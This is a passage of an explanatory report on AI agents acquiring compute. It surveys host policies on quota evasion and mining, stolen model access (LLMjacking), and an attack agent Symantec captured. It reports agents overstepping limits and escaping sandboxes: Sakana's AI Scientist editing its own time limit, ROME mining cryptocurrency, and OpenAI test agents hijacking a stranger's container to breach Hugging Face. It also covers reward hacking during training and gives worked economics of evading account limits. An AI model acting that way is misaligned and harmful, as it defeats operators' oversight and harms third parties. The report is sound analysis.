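Other hosts have shorter rules, and their wording affects what counts as a breach. The clause against avoiding fees and quotas in AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) depends on the customer's intent. AWS allows one account per email address, but someone with several addresses can open several accounts, and its terms provide for organisations with many member accounts. Having ten AWS accounts is therefore not evidence of evasion by itself. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Anyscale, a company that runs AI workloads, bars use "in excess of published usage limits" and does not mention intent. An agent that exceeded a limit by accident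 would breach Anyscale's rule but probably not the AWS one. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Isorun, a small host that runs agents in sandboxes, comes closest to describing what an evasive agent would do. It forbids customers to create multiple accounts in order to "fragment usage across identities".

Some hosts also forbid customers to get around limits set by other companies. Runloop, which supplies sandboxes for AI workflows, forbids customers to use its service to bypass the usage limits of anyone's system. DigitalOcean's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bars customers from avoiding the limits on a "System", which it defines just as broadly. It also forbids activity meant to hide the customer's identity, which would cover an agent signing up under a series of invented names. DigitalOcean may suspend a customer even for a violation that the customer did not intend or authorise.

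AI companies' terms also apply to agents, because they cover the use of a model on any platform. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* tells users not to have agents create or manage multiple accounts "to evade detection or circumvent platform safeguards". It lists this under large-scale abuse, alongside spam and click fraud. An agent that openly set up one account for each department of a company would not break this rule. One that opened fifty free accounts probably would if a limit of one free account per person counts as a safeguard, but Anthropic does not say whether it does.

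A single act can therefore breach several contracts. Suppose an agent running on Anthropic's model in a Runloop sandbox opens twenty free accounts at Hoody. The operator has broken Hoody's rule on free accounts, Runloop's rule on limits set by other services and probably Anthropic's guidance. Of the three companies, only Hoody has a list of the accounts, and it may not know that one agent opened them all.

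### Disproportionate load

An agent can cause trouble without exceeding any quota. GitHub's *Terms for Additional Products and Features* (2026) address this for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, such as tests, when developers change their code. Customers may not use it for anything that places a burden on GitHub's servers "disproportionate to the benefits provided to users". GitHub adds that a job of little benefit may be acceptable if it is also light.

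This standard sets no fixed limit on the number of jobs. Five hundred test runs for a widely used program could be acceptable, while fifty runs by an agent that keeps retrying the same failing test might not be. A customer, or an agent trying to follow the rules, therefore can't work out the limit in advance. GitHub also has a clearer rule about purpose, which is that work on its machines must relate to the software project that the code belongs to. An agent could not use Actions to clean a company's sales records, even if the job put little load on the servers.

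DigitalOcean similarly forbids customers from taking a disproportionate share of a shared system, and may require them to fix faulty code that interferes with other customers. AWS sometimes treats heavy use as a pricing matter. Under its *Service Terms* (2026), customers who exceed the allowance on a flat-rate content delivery plan may get slower service or have to move to different pricing.

### When a second account is worth having

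If each account has a quota of *q* units of compute, *n* accounts have a total quota of *nq*. Let *v* be the value of one unit and *c* the cost of a new identity that the host will accept. If the compute is free, an extra account is profitable when *vq* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a host gives each customer a free server worth $10 a month and asks only for an email address. An agent might create the address and fill in the form for ten cents' worth of model use. Fifty accounts would then cost $5 and yield $500 of compute in the first month. If the host also required a phone number that cost $12 to obtain, each account would lose about $2 in the first month. But the quota renews every month and the agent pays for the identity only once, so after two months the account would be about $8 ahead. In general, an account is profitable if the compute it provides before it is closed is worth more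 than the account cost to create. A host can respond by making identities more expensive, giving less away or closing surplus accounts sooner.

Agents mainly change *c*. Hosts have long benefited from the fact that few people would fill in the same form fifty times to get fifty small servers, but the tedium does not deter an agent.

Hosts can also look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or network address. If each account has a 5% chance of exposing the whole group before the group has produced anything, a group of twenty survives with a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%, and its expected yield is 7.2 quotas rather than 20. A twenty-first account would slightly reduce that yield. The 5% is invented, and the chance would probably be higher for accounts that one agent opened from one machine. Linking still has an advantage over charging for identities. If an identity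 costs less than its quota is worth, the agent gains from every account it adds, whereas linking makes each new account a risk to all the others.

Hoody's ban on registering again also depends on recognising the terminated customer, so it has little effect on one who returns with a new email address and card.

The arithmetic also explains why research centres' rules focus on jobs while commercial hosts' rules focus on accounts. A login at a research centre normally requires a university post, a place on a course or a sponsor, so *c* is very high. A second login would not help much either, because the allocation belongs to the project, and *n* logins on one project still share *q*. Similarly, fifty workers spawned under one account share its quota and use it up faster, unless the host sets its limit for each process or session.

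Paying customers have less to gain from evasion because they are billed for each extra account. AWS customers can also request a larger quota, but the service terms require the information in the request to be accurate and not misleading. An agent that made up a business reason would put its operator in breach, even if AWS granted the increase. Evasion is therefore most rewarding where compute is free, and much of what Hoody's and Isorun's rules say on accounts concerns free tiers.

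### Why hosts ban mining

Cryptocurrency mining means doing large numbers of calculations for a chance to earn new coins. It needs no customers and hardly any data, and a miner can start or stop at any moment. Almost any spare compute can therefore be used to earn money, which gives people a reason to collect compute they have no other use for. An agent could also spend the coins on more servers, since some hosts accept cryptocurrency from software without asking who is behind it.

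In August 2025, AWS's *Service Terms* (2025) allowed cryptocurrency mining with the company's prior written approval. By May 2026, clause 1.25 of the terms banned it outright. DigitalOcean still allows mining with explicit written permission. Runloop and Hoody ban it, and Hoody's ban also covers services that pay tokens for storage space.

Hosts probably ban mining because it usually earns less than the rent on general-purpose servers, so someone who does it anyway is probably not paying the full price. The account may be a free trial, or the card or password may belong to someone else. Hosts can also recognise mining more easily than a missing permission. Hoody lists "mining signatures" among the signals its automated systems look for. A mining ban thus works as a proxy rule, forbidding a detectable activity that often accompanies unpermitted use the host cannot detect.

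GitHub bans mining through Actions even when the job runs on the customer's own hardware, so load on the host's machines cannot be the only concern. The University of Florida's ban extends to volunteer computing such as Folding@Home, which uses donated processor time for medical research and earns the donor nothing. This keeps the cluster's hours for the projects that received them.

As a proxy, the mining ban is both too broad and too narrow. It applies to a customer who pays in full and mines as an experiment, but not to an agent that opens fifty free accounts and uses them all for legitimate data cleaning.

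### Which rules name agents

The rules reach agents in different ways.

| Organisation | How its rules reach an agent | What they restrict |
|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | By name | Submitting jobs, repeating work or starting subagents without approval |
| NERSC, Purdue RCAC, NSF NCAR, CHTC | By name | How agents may work, with the user responsible |
| Anthropic | By name | Multiple accounts used to evade detection or safeguards |
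| Hoody | By name for creating accounts, otherwise general wording | Extra accounts, quotas, tunnels and constant load |
| GitHub | Bots by name for registering accounts, otherwise general wording | Bot registration, disproportionate load and mining |
| AWS | General wording | Use intended to avoid fees or quotas |
| DigitalOcean | General wording | Avoiding limits, hiding identity and taking a disproportionate share |
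| Runloop | General wording | Bypassing usage limits on any system |

Google Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids customers to "circumvent any aspect of the Services", which is broad enough to include quotas. The policy also states that it applies to AI agents, but it takes its definition of an agent from the service terms, which cover only agents that a customer creates, orchestrates or initiates within Google's own agentic services. An agent that runs on a laptop and holds a Google Cloud key falls outside that definition. The ban on circumvention still covers it, because the customer is using the service through the agent. The sentence about agents therefore clarifies the policy for customers of Google's agent products but adds no new prohibition.

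None of the large hosts in this comparison (AWS, Google Cloud, GitHub and DigitalOcean) has a general rule against agents acquiring compute. The closest rules restrict how accounts are created rather than how compute is acquired. Among the large hosts, this is GitHub's ban on accounts registered by bots, and among the smaller ones, it is Hoody's clause on account creation.

A general ban would make little commercial sense, because hosts want agents' business and automatic purchasing is much of what they sell. It would also be hard to apply, because a host cannot tell whether the operator approved a rental. Hosts write rules about quotas, accounts and load because they can measure those things.

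### Two hundred jobs

A researcher who wants to run one simulation with 200 different settings could write a short script that submits the 200 jobs in a loop, or ask an agent to submit them. The cluster does the same work either way.

At Arizona, the script is ordinary research computing, but the agent may not submit the jobs without the researcher's approval. The policy also specifically bars agents from submitting large numbers of jobs unsupervised. If the agent writes the script and the researcher reads and runs it, Arizona allows it because it treats the agent as a coding assistant. The only difference may be who submits the jobs, so the rule does almost nothing to protect the cluster unless the researcher actually reads the script.

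A plain script that resubmits every failed job is not "agentic AI" under Arizona's definition, because it contains no AI. But the policy specifically prohibits an agent from looking at thirty failures, doubling the memory request and resubmitting the jobs. One reason to treat them differently is that a script written to submit 200 jobs will normally stop at 200, while an agent may keep finding sensible reasons to submit another batch. However, Arizona's agent policy does not cover a badly written loop, which can also run all night.

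Purdue would let the agent submit the jobs through the scheduler with a time limit on each, but those limits do not cap the total. If each job used 32 cores for up to four hours, 200 jobs could consume 25,600 core-hours without any job exceeding its limit. NCAR would expect the researcher to review the job scripts, and it advises calling the help desk before any large run, with or without an agent. NERSC would hold the researcher responsible either way. CHTC would let the agent draft the submission file, as long as it did not then check from the login node every few seconds whether the jobs had finished. At Michigan State, requesting far more memory than the jobs need would break the rules whether a script or an agent did it.

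Most commercial hosts treat scripts and AI agents alike. An AWS customer may use either to start 200 servers within the quota, and GitHub would weigh burden against benefit in the same way for both. Running the 200 jobs on twenty free Hoody accounts would breach Hoody's rules in either case. The clause that names AI agents also covers other "automated systems", including sign-up scripts. Anthropic's guidance is the exception, because a script that never calls a model does not use Anthropic's service.

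Staff may be unable to tell the script from the agent in the scheduler's records, because both submit jobs seconds apart under the researcher's name. Arizona allows its staff to stop activity that is "consistent with" an unsupervised agent and, when practical, to contact the user afterwards. A researcher running an ordinary script could therefore lose 200 jobs under a policy that does not apply to them, and then have to convince staff that no agent was involved.

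## Hijacking machines and model accounts

Criminals were hijacking other people's machines and accounts long before AI agents existed, and they are still behind most of the known cases. A few agents, however, have taken compute that nobody told them to take. Since 2024 criminals have also been stealing access to AI models, which makes the problem harder to contain because they can use that access to run an agent that searches for more to steal.

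### What a hijacker takes

A botnet is a set of hijacked machines controlled from one source. Each machine contributes some processor time and bandwidth, but its network address is often more useful. Many websites block addresses with a history of abuse, and the address of a family's router or an office computer usually has no such history. Traffic sent through the machine seems to come from its owner, who may notice only a slow connection until services start blocking the address.

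Cryptojacking is hijacking compute to mine cryptocurrency. The thief uses the victim's processor time and electricity and keeps the coins. If the machine is in an office, the victim pays a higher electricity bill and work slows down. If it is in the cloud, the thief may start extra servers, which the host charges to the victim's account.

LLMjacking is hijacking paid or private access to a hosted AI model. Commercial providers charge by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word, and bill the victim for the tokens the thief uses. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) compares a model key to a credit card number, because anyone who has it can spend on the account. A victim that runs a model on its own machines loses time on its graphics processors and gets no provider's bill that would reveal the theft. The thief also acts under the victim's name, so a provider that detects abuse will suspend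 the victim's account and may never learn who was using it.

### From botnets to agents

Botnets could spread without human help well before language models existed. Mirai, malware that appeared in 2016, automatically found and took over internet-connected cameras and routers, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic. But Mirai repeated the same few steps on every device, so it could take over only the kinds its creators had planned for, whereas an agent built on a language model can read an error message and try something else.

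Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026) dates the start of model theft to May 2024. Thieves at first used models already available in the victim's account. By September they were trying to enable other models themselves, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), which put the potential cost to a victim at more than $100,000 a day. Some thieves wanted free use for themselves, while others sold access to people banned by a provider or to buyers in sanctioned countries.

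The trade soon became organised. In December 2025 and January 2026, decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, averaging 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Pillar Security, which discovered the campaign, linked it to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at reduced prices. Separate systems found the exposed models and tested them before the marketplace sold access to them.

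Thieves then began to use stolen models for their own agents. Citing activity that Sysdig observed on 12 June, Clark (2026) reports in *LLMjacking evolved* that attackers were using stolen AI compute to build tools for agent-run attacks. In November, The Hacker News reported Amazon's finding that attackers' agents had been searching exposed AI applications for model keys stored in them. Amazon's evidence came from its own decoys, and Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that little is known about the effect on real victims.

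### The agent that Symantec captured

Symantec, a security company, described the most detailed case on 21 October 2026. Its researchers ran an online decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. During the summer, somebody sent the decoy the complete instructions for an attack agent, apparently expecting a working model to follow them.

According to Symantec, quoted in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), the human operators told the agent to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and quietly install cryptocurrency miners. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. In a directive they called "Skynet" mode, the operators told the model to keep repeating the cycle of scanning, infecting and mining on its own. They also gave it about 74 tools, some for controlling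 a botnet.

These orders left the model to choose the targets, the tool for each one and what to do when a step failed. Symantec's researchers wrote that the stolen model "plans and drives the attack", but this describes how the agent was designed to work. The decoy did not execute the attackers' tools (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*), so Symantec has the orders given to the agent but no record of what the agent would have decided or how well it would have carried out an attack.

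In this design, the owner of the exposed model pays for the planning, while other victims lose credentials, data and the processor time used for mining. In the captured case, the model was a decoy owned by Symantec, which lost nothing. The operators had presumably sent the same instructions to real models, but the decoy cannot show how many of those complied.

A day later, a second request from a different address asked the supposed model to decode a piece of text. The text contained a script for installing mining software, hiding it and erasing the logs, apparently written for servers that handle camera footage. Someone had prepared the script in advance, which left few decisions to the model. The decoy saved the script without running it, so this attempt mined no coins.

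The decoy's count of more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses includes everyone who contacted it. Most were looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or checking for exposed files. The 100,000 steps are only an upper limit set in the instructions. At ten seconds a step, reaching it would take more than eleven days of uninterrupted access to someone else's model.

The agent was following its operators' orders, and it was meant to hijack mainly models and the systems in front of them. Some headlines went further than the evidence. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the agent rogue and describes it as recruiting other agents. Symantec itself concluded, more modestly, that none of the techniques was new, but that combining them in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs, because "an operator can hand the model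 a goal and let it work".

### Who sells stolen access and who pays

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, covers thefts from real victims. It draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled that year. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in the Americas and Asia Pacific, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). In several cases the thieves had switched on AI services that the victim had never used.

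Google found that some criminals obtain access and others sell it. The sellers run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and send customers' requests through them. One, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) notes that a legitimate equivalent typically costs $100 to $250. Jet Night left one company with nearly $1 million in charges. It would have to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much, so victims probably lose far more than the sellers earn.

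Many of the buyers are developers looking for a bargain. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found resellers advertising on Chinese-language marketplaces and warns that they may give customers a worse model than advertised. Discounts sometimes reach 70% to 90%, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026). In *LLM raiders and how to repel them*, Kaspersky expects the number of attackers to grow as AI compute becomes more expensive, which would make stolen access more valuable.

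Google has seen victims charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total before their access was cut off, according to Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. One thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Another got round usage limits by continually creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud service. That thief also watched the provider's billing page, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, and so may have seen the charges before the victim did.

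These are the large cases that Google chose to publish. As Duggan points out, Google gives no number of incidents or victims and no total loss, so the figures cannot show what a typical theft costs. Google, Symantec, Sysdig, Okta and Palo Alto Networks all sell security services, which gives them little reason to publicise thefts as small as $40, though it does not make the cases they publish false.

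Much smaller bills can still do serious damage. KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that normally paid $180 a month and faced possible bankruptcy after someone used its stolen key to run up more than $82,000 in 48 hours. KPMG also mentions an app developer who noticed early and acted quickly when costs rose from a few cents a day to more than $120.

### How victims find out

Victims often first learn of the theft from their bill. Okta describes a software architect who opened his bill in April and found $25,000 of unauthorised usage. According to Palo Alto Networks, many providers set no limit on how many tokens an account can use and add up the charges over a billing cycle, so a thief can use an enormous number of tokens before the victim notices.

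A victim that doesn't pay for its tokens may not get even that warning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its model keys in March and used a substantial amount of credits. The credits were worth $600,000, and METR did not notice the theft for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). METR was not paying for the tokens, so the loss presumably fell on whoever had supplied the credits. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information.

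Sometimes the provider is the first to notice a theft. In October 2026 an AI provider alerted Comet, which makes a platform for testing AI applications, to unusual activity. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an intruder had taken 29 keys. Providers are well placed to detect this kind of theft because they can compare an account's requests with its past use. But use may also rise suddenly because a customer has launched a successful product, so a provider that cut off every such account would lose good customers.

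Palo Alto Networks says victims have very little recourse to recover what the AI services have billed, even after they discover the misuse. The AWS clause on unauthorised activity is consistent with this.

### Mining on AI gateways

Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on, but some attackers who reach AI systems still use them for mining. An AI gateway is software that passes an organisation's requests to one or more model providers, and it often holds the keys to the organisation's paid accounts. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported cases of attackers using gateways to mine cryptocurrency. (Bedrock is AWS's service for hosted models.) Mining creates new coins, so the gateway's owner loses compute rather than cryptocurrency. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath,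 August 2026) described attacks on exposed AI systems that involved both credential theft and mining.

Mining seems a poor use of a gateway. Software that mostly forwards text can run on a small server, and if that server rents for $50 a month, the thief gets at most $50 worth of compute a month, unless the gateway also gives access to an account that can start more servers. A model key on the same machine might allow charges of $100,000 a day. Mining may still suit a thief who cannot sell model access.

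### Whether stolen access can sustain its own growth

An agent can use a hijacked model to plan its next theft, which it can't do with a hijacked camera that sends traffic or a hijacked server that mines coins. The compute it takes can therefore keep it running while it looks for more. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if organisations leave these resources unprotected. The technology site The Decoder made a stronger claim about Symantec's agent, calling the attacks "self-sustaining" in the title of an article that Le Fil IA's *Un agent IA en « mode Skynet » détourne des modèles* (2026) summarises.

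For growth to sustain itself, four things have to be true:

1. Stolen access can run the agent.
2. The agent can use it to find more access.
3. The agent can move to the new access when the old access fails.
4. It gains access faster than it loses it.

There is good evidence that an agent can run on stolen access. Google found thieves running their own agents on hijacked accounts. One thief had installed a program that asked a model what to do and carried out its commands. Cost is not much of an obstacle. At a hypothetical five cents a step, the 100,000 steps that Symantec's operators allowed would cost $5,000, so one theft of $1 million would pay for 200 such runs.

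The evidence that agents can find more access is weaker. Amazon caught agents looking for model keys, and the agent Symantec observed had been instructed to look for new targets, but both companies were watching decoys. Breaking into a decoy takes some skill, though real keys may be better protected. No one has published how many usable keys an agent finds in a day.

An agent that loses its model cannot work out how to replace it, because the model did the thinking, so ordinary software has to keep a list of spare keys and switch to the next one. This software is easy to write but fails once the list runs out. Even professional sellers have trouble maintaining access. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Jet Night has admitted to outages, which Google thinks happen when victims notice the theft and revoke their keys.

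How soon victims react largely determines whether the agent gains access faster than it loses it. Suppose an agent running on one stolen key finds *r* more usable keys a day, and a key lasts *L* days before someone revokes it. Each key then leads to *r* × *L* others, and the stock of keys grows only if *r* × *L* is greater than one. If the agent finds a key every five days, *r* is 0.2. If keys last three weeks, about as long as Duggan reports for the METR key, each one leads to roughly four more. If they last two days, each one leads to an average of 0.4, and the agent soon runs out.

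Spending limits have a similar effect. Suppose the agent needs a full $5,000 run to find one usable key, and each victim's account stops at $1,000. Each stolen key then covers only a fifth of the cost of finding the next one, however slowly the agent works, unless the limit renews before the owner notices. Without a limit, heavy use finds keys sooner but produces a bill that someone will question. Light use does less searching but may go unnoticed for months, since a large company could easily miss an extra $5 a day.

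The supply of keys is also uneven, and many thieves compete for them. Tens of thousands of addresses contacted Symantec's one decoy, so an agent that finds an exposed model will probably have to share it. But a single large theft can release many credentials at once. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users downloaded a tampered version of LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway, about 49,000 times in October 2026. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which models they could reach. Palo Alto Networks has seen resellers use stolen credentials within minutes.

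Stolen models are also unreliable because their owners can switch them off at any time, and a model on someone's own server may be too weak to plan an attack. Whoever controls the model can read everything the agent sends it, which is how Symantec obtained the operators' instructions. A decoy could also hijack the agent by sending back false commands, which the agent's software might run as if a model had chosen them.

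Humans still did much of the work in these cases. They wrote the agents' instructions, built the tools, prepared the mining script and ran the storefronts. They also receive the money from mining or resale and decide whether to spend it on more servers. An agent with its own wallet could do that too, but the published accounts of Symantec's agent describe no such plan. "Cheap" and "autonomous" fairly describe what its operators were trying to build, but calling it "self-sustaining" assumes a rate of growth that nobody has measured.

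LLMjacking is also not self-replication, because the thief gets no copy of the model. Even a thousand stolen keys may come from the same few providers, which can revoke them and look for the same instructions arriving from other accounts. These measures would not stop an agent that used models on private servers, where each owner has to discover the theft separately. Nor would they stop an agent that needed no keys because it ran its own copy of a model on hijacked machines, though those machines would have to be much more powerful than a camera or a home router.

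## Agents that took compute on no one's instruction

The agent that Symantec captured had orders to take over other people's machines. In a few other cases, agents have taken compute, or used it for something nobody approved, without anyone telling them to. The two best-documented cases involve ROME, a coding agent, and a group of OpenAI test agents. ROME mined cryptocurrency on its developers' graphics processors during training. The OpenAI agents used a stranger's rented machine as a base when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026.

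A milder case, from August 2024, involved the AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results. Sakana limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, its code kept relaunching itself, and processes piled up until a person stepped in. The damage was small, but the system had given itself more compute than its operator had allowed.

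### ROME

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME, an AI agent, on one of Alibaba's language models. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt ran in a sandbox designed to restrict the agent's network access.

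The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident in about a page. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured filter or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

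To find the source, the team compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its own system records and the logs of the training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team could see in the logs of those episodes that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. Those steps were not part of any task's instructions, and the agent did not need them to complete the tasks.

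According to the paper, the agent used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which took capacity away from training and raised its cost. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address that could have let someone outside control the server despite the firewall. The processors already belonged to the training project, so the agent diverted compute rather than obtaining new machines. The team was both the operator and the resource owner, and it had not agreed to the mining or the connection.

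The team responded by changing the training data. It sorted the problems in its logs into three groups, covering security, obedience to limits and honesty about actions. It then built practice tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job that nudges the agent towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. For each task, it gave the model an example of safe behaviour to learn from. The team's account of the incident gives no measurement of whether the mining stopped.

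The team also gives no figures for the cryptocurrency mined, the processor hours used or the number of episodes. The description would fit a mining program that ran for weeks or one that ran for a few minutes at a time. The team does not identify the version of the model that was running, the owner of the outside address or the wallet that would have received the coins.

The published evidence does not rule out an outsider's involvement. Criminals hide mining programs in software packages. If the agent had installed one while working on a task, the firewall would have flagged mining traffic during that episode, and the log would have shown the agent starting the step that caused it. The team rules out task prompts that asked for mining, but does not mention checking for such a package. The team's reading, that the agent acted spontaneously, is still the more natural one, because the team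 read the logs and describes the agent as taking the initiative.

### A stranger's machine at Modal

ExploitGym tests whether an agent can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access and no intended way to contact the others.

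The agents bypassed both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

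By the morning of 9 July, agents were running code on a machine hosted by Modal, a New York company that rents out compute for AI work. Reuters first reported Modal's role, according to Fortune (2026). The machine was running a customer's application in a container (a closed-off environment for one program). Modal said in a statement that the application let anyone on the internet run code without a login. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face traced it to an unknown third party, who had labelled it CyberGym after another hacking benchmark.

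OpenAI and Modal agree that the agents took over a Modal customer's container but did not break into Modal's platform or reach other customers. Modal was the host, and the customer was the resource owner. Some early coverage, such as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), counted Modal as a second company that the agents had hacked.

It is less obvious whether the customer had consented, because the owner's wishes are harder to establish when an application runs strangers' code than when someone steals a password. Anyone who publishes such an application invites some use of it, and an agent that submitted one small program might have done nothing wrong. But the agents took full control of the container and used it for days to attack another company, and nobody could reasonably think that publishing the application gave permission for that.

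In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says the agents sent requests through the container to outside services, using credentials that other people had accidentally exposed, and published the results where other agents could find them. It says they also used the container to work inside Hugging Face's systems and, on 12 July, to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

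The list includes no mining or copying of a model. The agents already had plenty of processing power at OpenAI, but they lacked a reliable outside connection. Hugging Face had rejected requests from some of them as bot traffic because the requests came from an OpenAI server. The container gave their traffic a different address, as a home router does in a botnet.

The container was only part of the compute that OpenAI's agents took between May and July:

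| Compute | Resource owner | What the agents used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Small hosted applications on Hugging Face, in May | Users whose login tokens were exposed online | Relaying web requests |
| Container at Modal | An unknown Modal customer | Reaching the internet and attacking Hugging Face |
| Account at a storage service, "Organization 1" | A user of that service | Storing credentials, data and attack files |
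| 41 data-processing workers | Hugging Face | Reaching more credentials and private data |
| Research servers and cloud account | OpenAI | Gaining administrator access and creating public entry points |

In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts that the agents had accessed on four services besides Hugging Face. The agents used one as a relay, which matches the Modal container, and one for storage, which matches the Organization 1 account. They only read data from the other two.

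The May case is a simpler example of compute acquisition. During a research run unrelated to the July attack, agents were looking for a file they could not reach. They found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, and an agent used one to hijack an account and start a small application there that passed web requests along. The application's first recorded job was a Google search for the missing file. Less than twenty minutes after it started, agents used it to hijack a different person's account and set up another application there. Their aim seems to have been only to find the file.

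On 19 July, agents also created load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across servers, in OpenAI's own cloud account. Cloud hosts normally charge for load balancers. As in the DN42 case, the agents acquired services on their operator's account without its approval. The load balancers may also have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

### Who noticed and who had to act

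Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. On 13 July the company shut the agents out of its systems and, according to METR, asked Modal to shut them out of the customer's container as well. The agents had been using the container for about four days. Modal's statement mentions no alarm of its own.

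Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it was or whose. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, eleven days after they first ran code at Modal. It made the connection after investigating an alert about its research systems and finding Hugging Face credentials among the files stored at Organization 1.

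OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

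Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials because of a test it had no part in. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, began removing the agents' public files from the Organization 1 account, and on 25 July halted all training and use of the research model. Modal's customer could have kept the agents out of its container by requiring a login. Modal could cut off access once it knew about the problem, but the warning came from Hugging Face, which had neither rented the container nor sent the agents.

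The lockout may have made less difference than these events suggest. METR found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators it identified, had stopped running early on 12 July. METR does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face's chief executive later said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement does not settle who is legally liable.

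### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why an agent might take compute without being told to. It may have developed a goal of gaining resources. Training may have rewarded it for completing tasks by any means, permitted or not. It may be imitating its training text, which includes many descriptions of people mining cryptocurrency and breaking into computers. Or its developers may have set up the task or the sandbox badly. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

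| Explanation | Taking compute should be most common when | It should stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of gaining resources | Compute is easy to take, whatever the task | The agent cannot take more, even if its task is finished |
| Reward for any path to the task | The permitted path is blocked | The agent can succeed honestly, or more compute no longer helps |
| Imitation of training text | The situation resembles such text | Developers remove the text from training |
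| Faulty set-up | Tasks are broken or limits are missing | Developers repair the tasks and limits |

A missing limit can give an agent the opportunity to take compute, and a broken task can give it a reason to look for another way to finish. Repairing the limit may therefore stop the behaviour without revealing why the agent tried it. If Sakana had put its time limit where the AI Scientist could not edit it, the edits would have stopped whatever their cause.

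### Why OpenAI's agents took other people's machines

The evidence suggests that the main causes in the OpenAI case were broken tasks combined with training that had rewarded shortcuts. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

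The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. According to OpenAI, models have found correct answers to 78% of the tasks. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the models found some of those answers by an unintended method.

OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time, but the website provided no way to set it. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. An agent that has learned from episodes like this may treat access restrictions as part of the exercise.

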